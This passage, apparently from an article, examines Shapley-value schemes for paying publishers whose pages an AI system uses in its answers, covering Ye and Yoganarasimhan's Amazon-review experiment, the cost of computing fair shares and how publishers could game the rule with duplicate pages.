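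Under this rule, substitutes reduce a source's value but don't eliminate it. If 12 sites carried the election results, each would have a value of 0.5. By Morrissey's argument, publishers would do worse, because the buyer could pick one site and ignore the other 11. Sites with substitutes would get their Shapley value only if the buyer agreed, or was required, to pay by that rule.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan used Amazon product reviews to test how far simpler rules differ from the Shapley value. They wrote two questions for each of 24 products and retrieved the eight most relevant reviews for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the reviews, then scored how much useful information each summary covered. For a question about the quality of a game controller, the most valuable review had a Shapley value of 1.83 and the least valuable, which mostly praised the fast shipping, had 0.17.

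An equal split missed the Shapley values by 158% on average, while weighting each review by its relevance to the question missed by 32%. The 158% figure overstates the difference between the two rules, because a percentage error becomes enormous when the correct value is close to zero, as it is for the shipping review. Both rules were off by about a third of a point, when the average review was worth 1.08 points. An equal split mainly overpays sources that contributed almost nothing.

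Ye and Yoganarasimhan criticise charging per crawl because the AI company pays whether or not the page affects an answer. The collective's rules, as Deck quotes them, improve on this by distinguishing an article that is displayed and credited from one used to check a fact. But if Scout displayed A, B and C with credit, they would apparently count the same, even though only C was irreplaceable.

Cost is the obstacle to using Shapley values, because with eight sources the AI has to write and score a summary for each of 255 possible combinations. Ye and Yoganarasimhan paid about $1.30 per question to do this. At $5 per thousand answers, the payment to be divided is half a cent per answer, so calculating the fair shares would cost about 260 times as much as the payment itself.

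They reduce the cost by grouping sources that say similar things, valuing each group as one source, and splitting that value equally among its members. The coarsest version they report had an average error of 26% and cost about 2% of the full amount, which is still 2.6 cents per question, or five times the payment. A cheaper AI model would cut the cost by a further 98%, to well under a tenth of a cent, and a company could also run the method on only a random sample of questions. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to use crude rules than it first appears, though nobody has shown that the method works as well on news articles as on short product reviews.

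A fair division would also invite new ways of cheating. Suppose B's owner publishes the election results twice. Three pages now share the 6 points, each gets 2, and B's owner collects 4 instead of 3. Ye and Yoganarasimhan say that their rule discourages duplicates because each copy is worth less than the original was, but the owner can still gain from the two copies combined. An AI company could stop this by treating all of an owner's copies as one page. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also expect secrecy about how AI systems choose their sources to deter manipulation, but secrecy stops publishers from checking what they earn.

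The Shapley value also does not reflect what an article cost to produce, as they acknowledge. A newspaper that uncovers a fraud gets the same credit for the facts as each site that rewrites its findings. Paying extra to whoever published first would require a reliable way to tell rewritten stories from independently reported ones.
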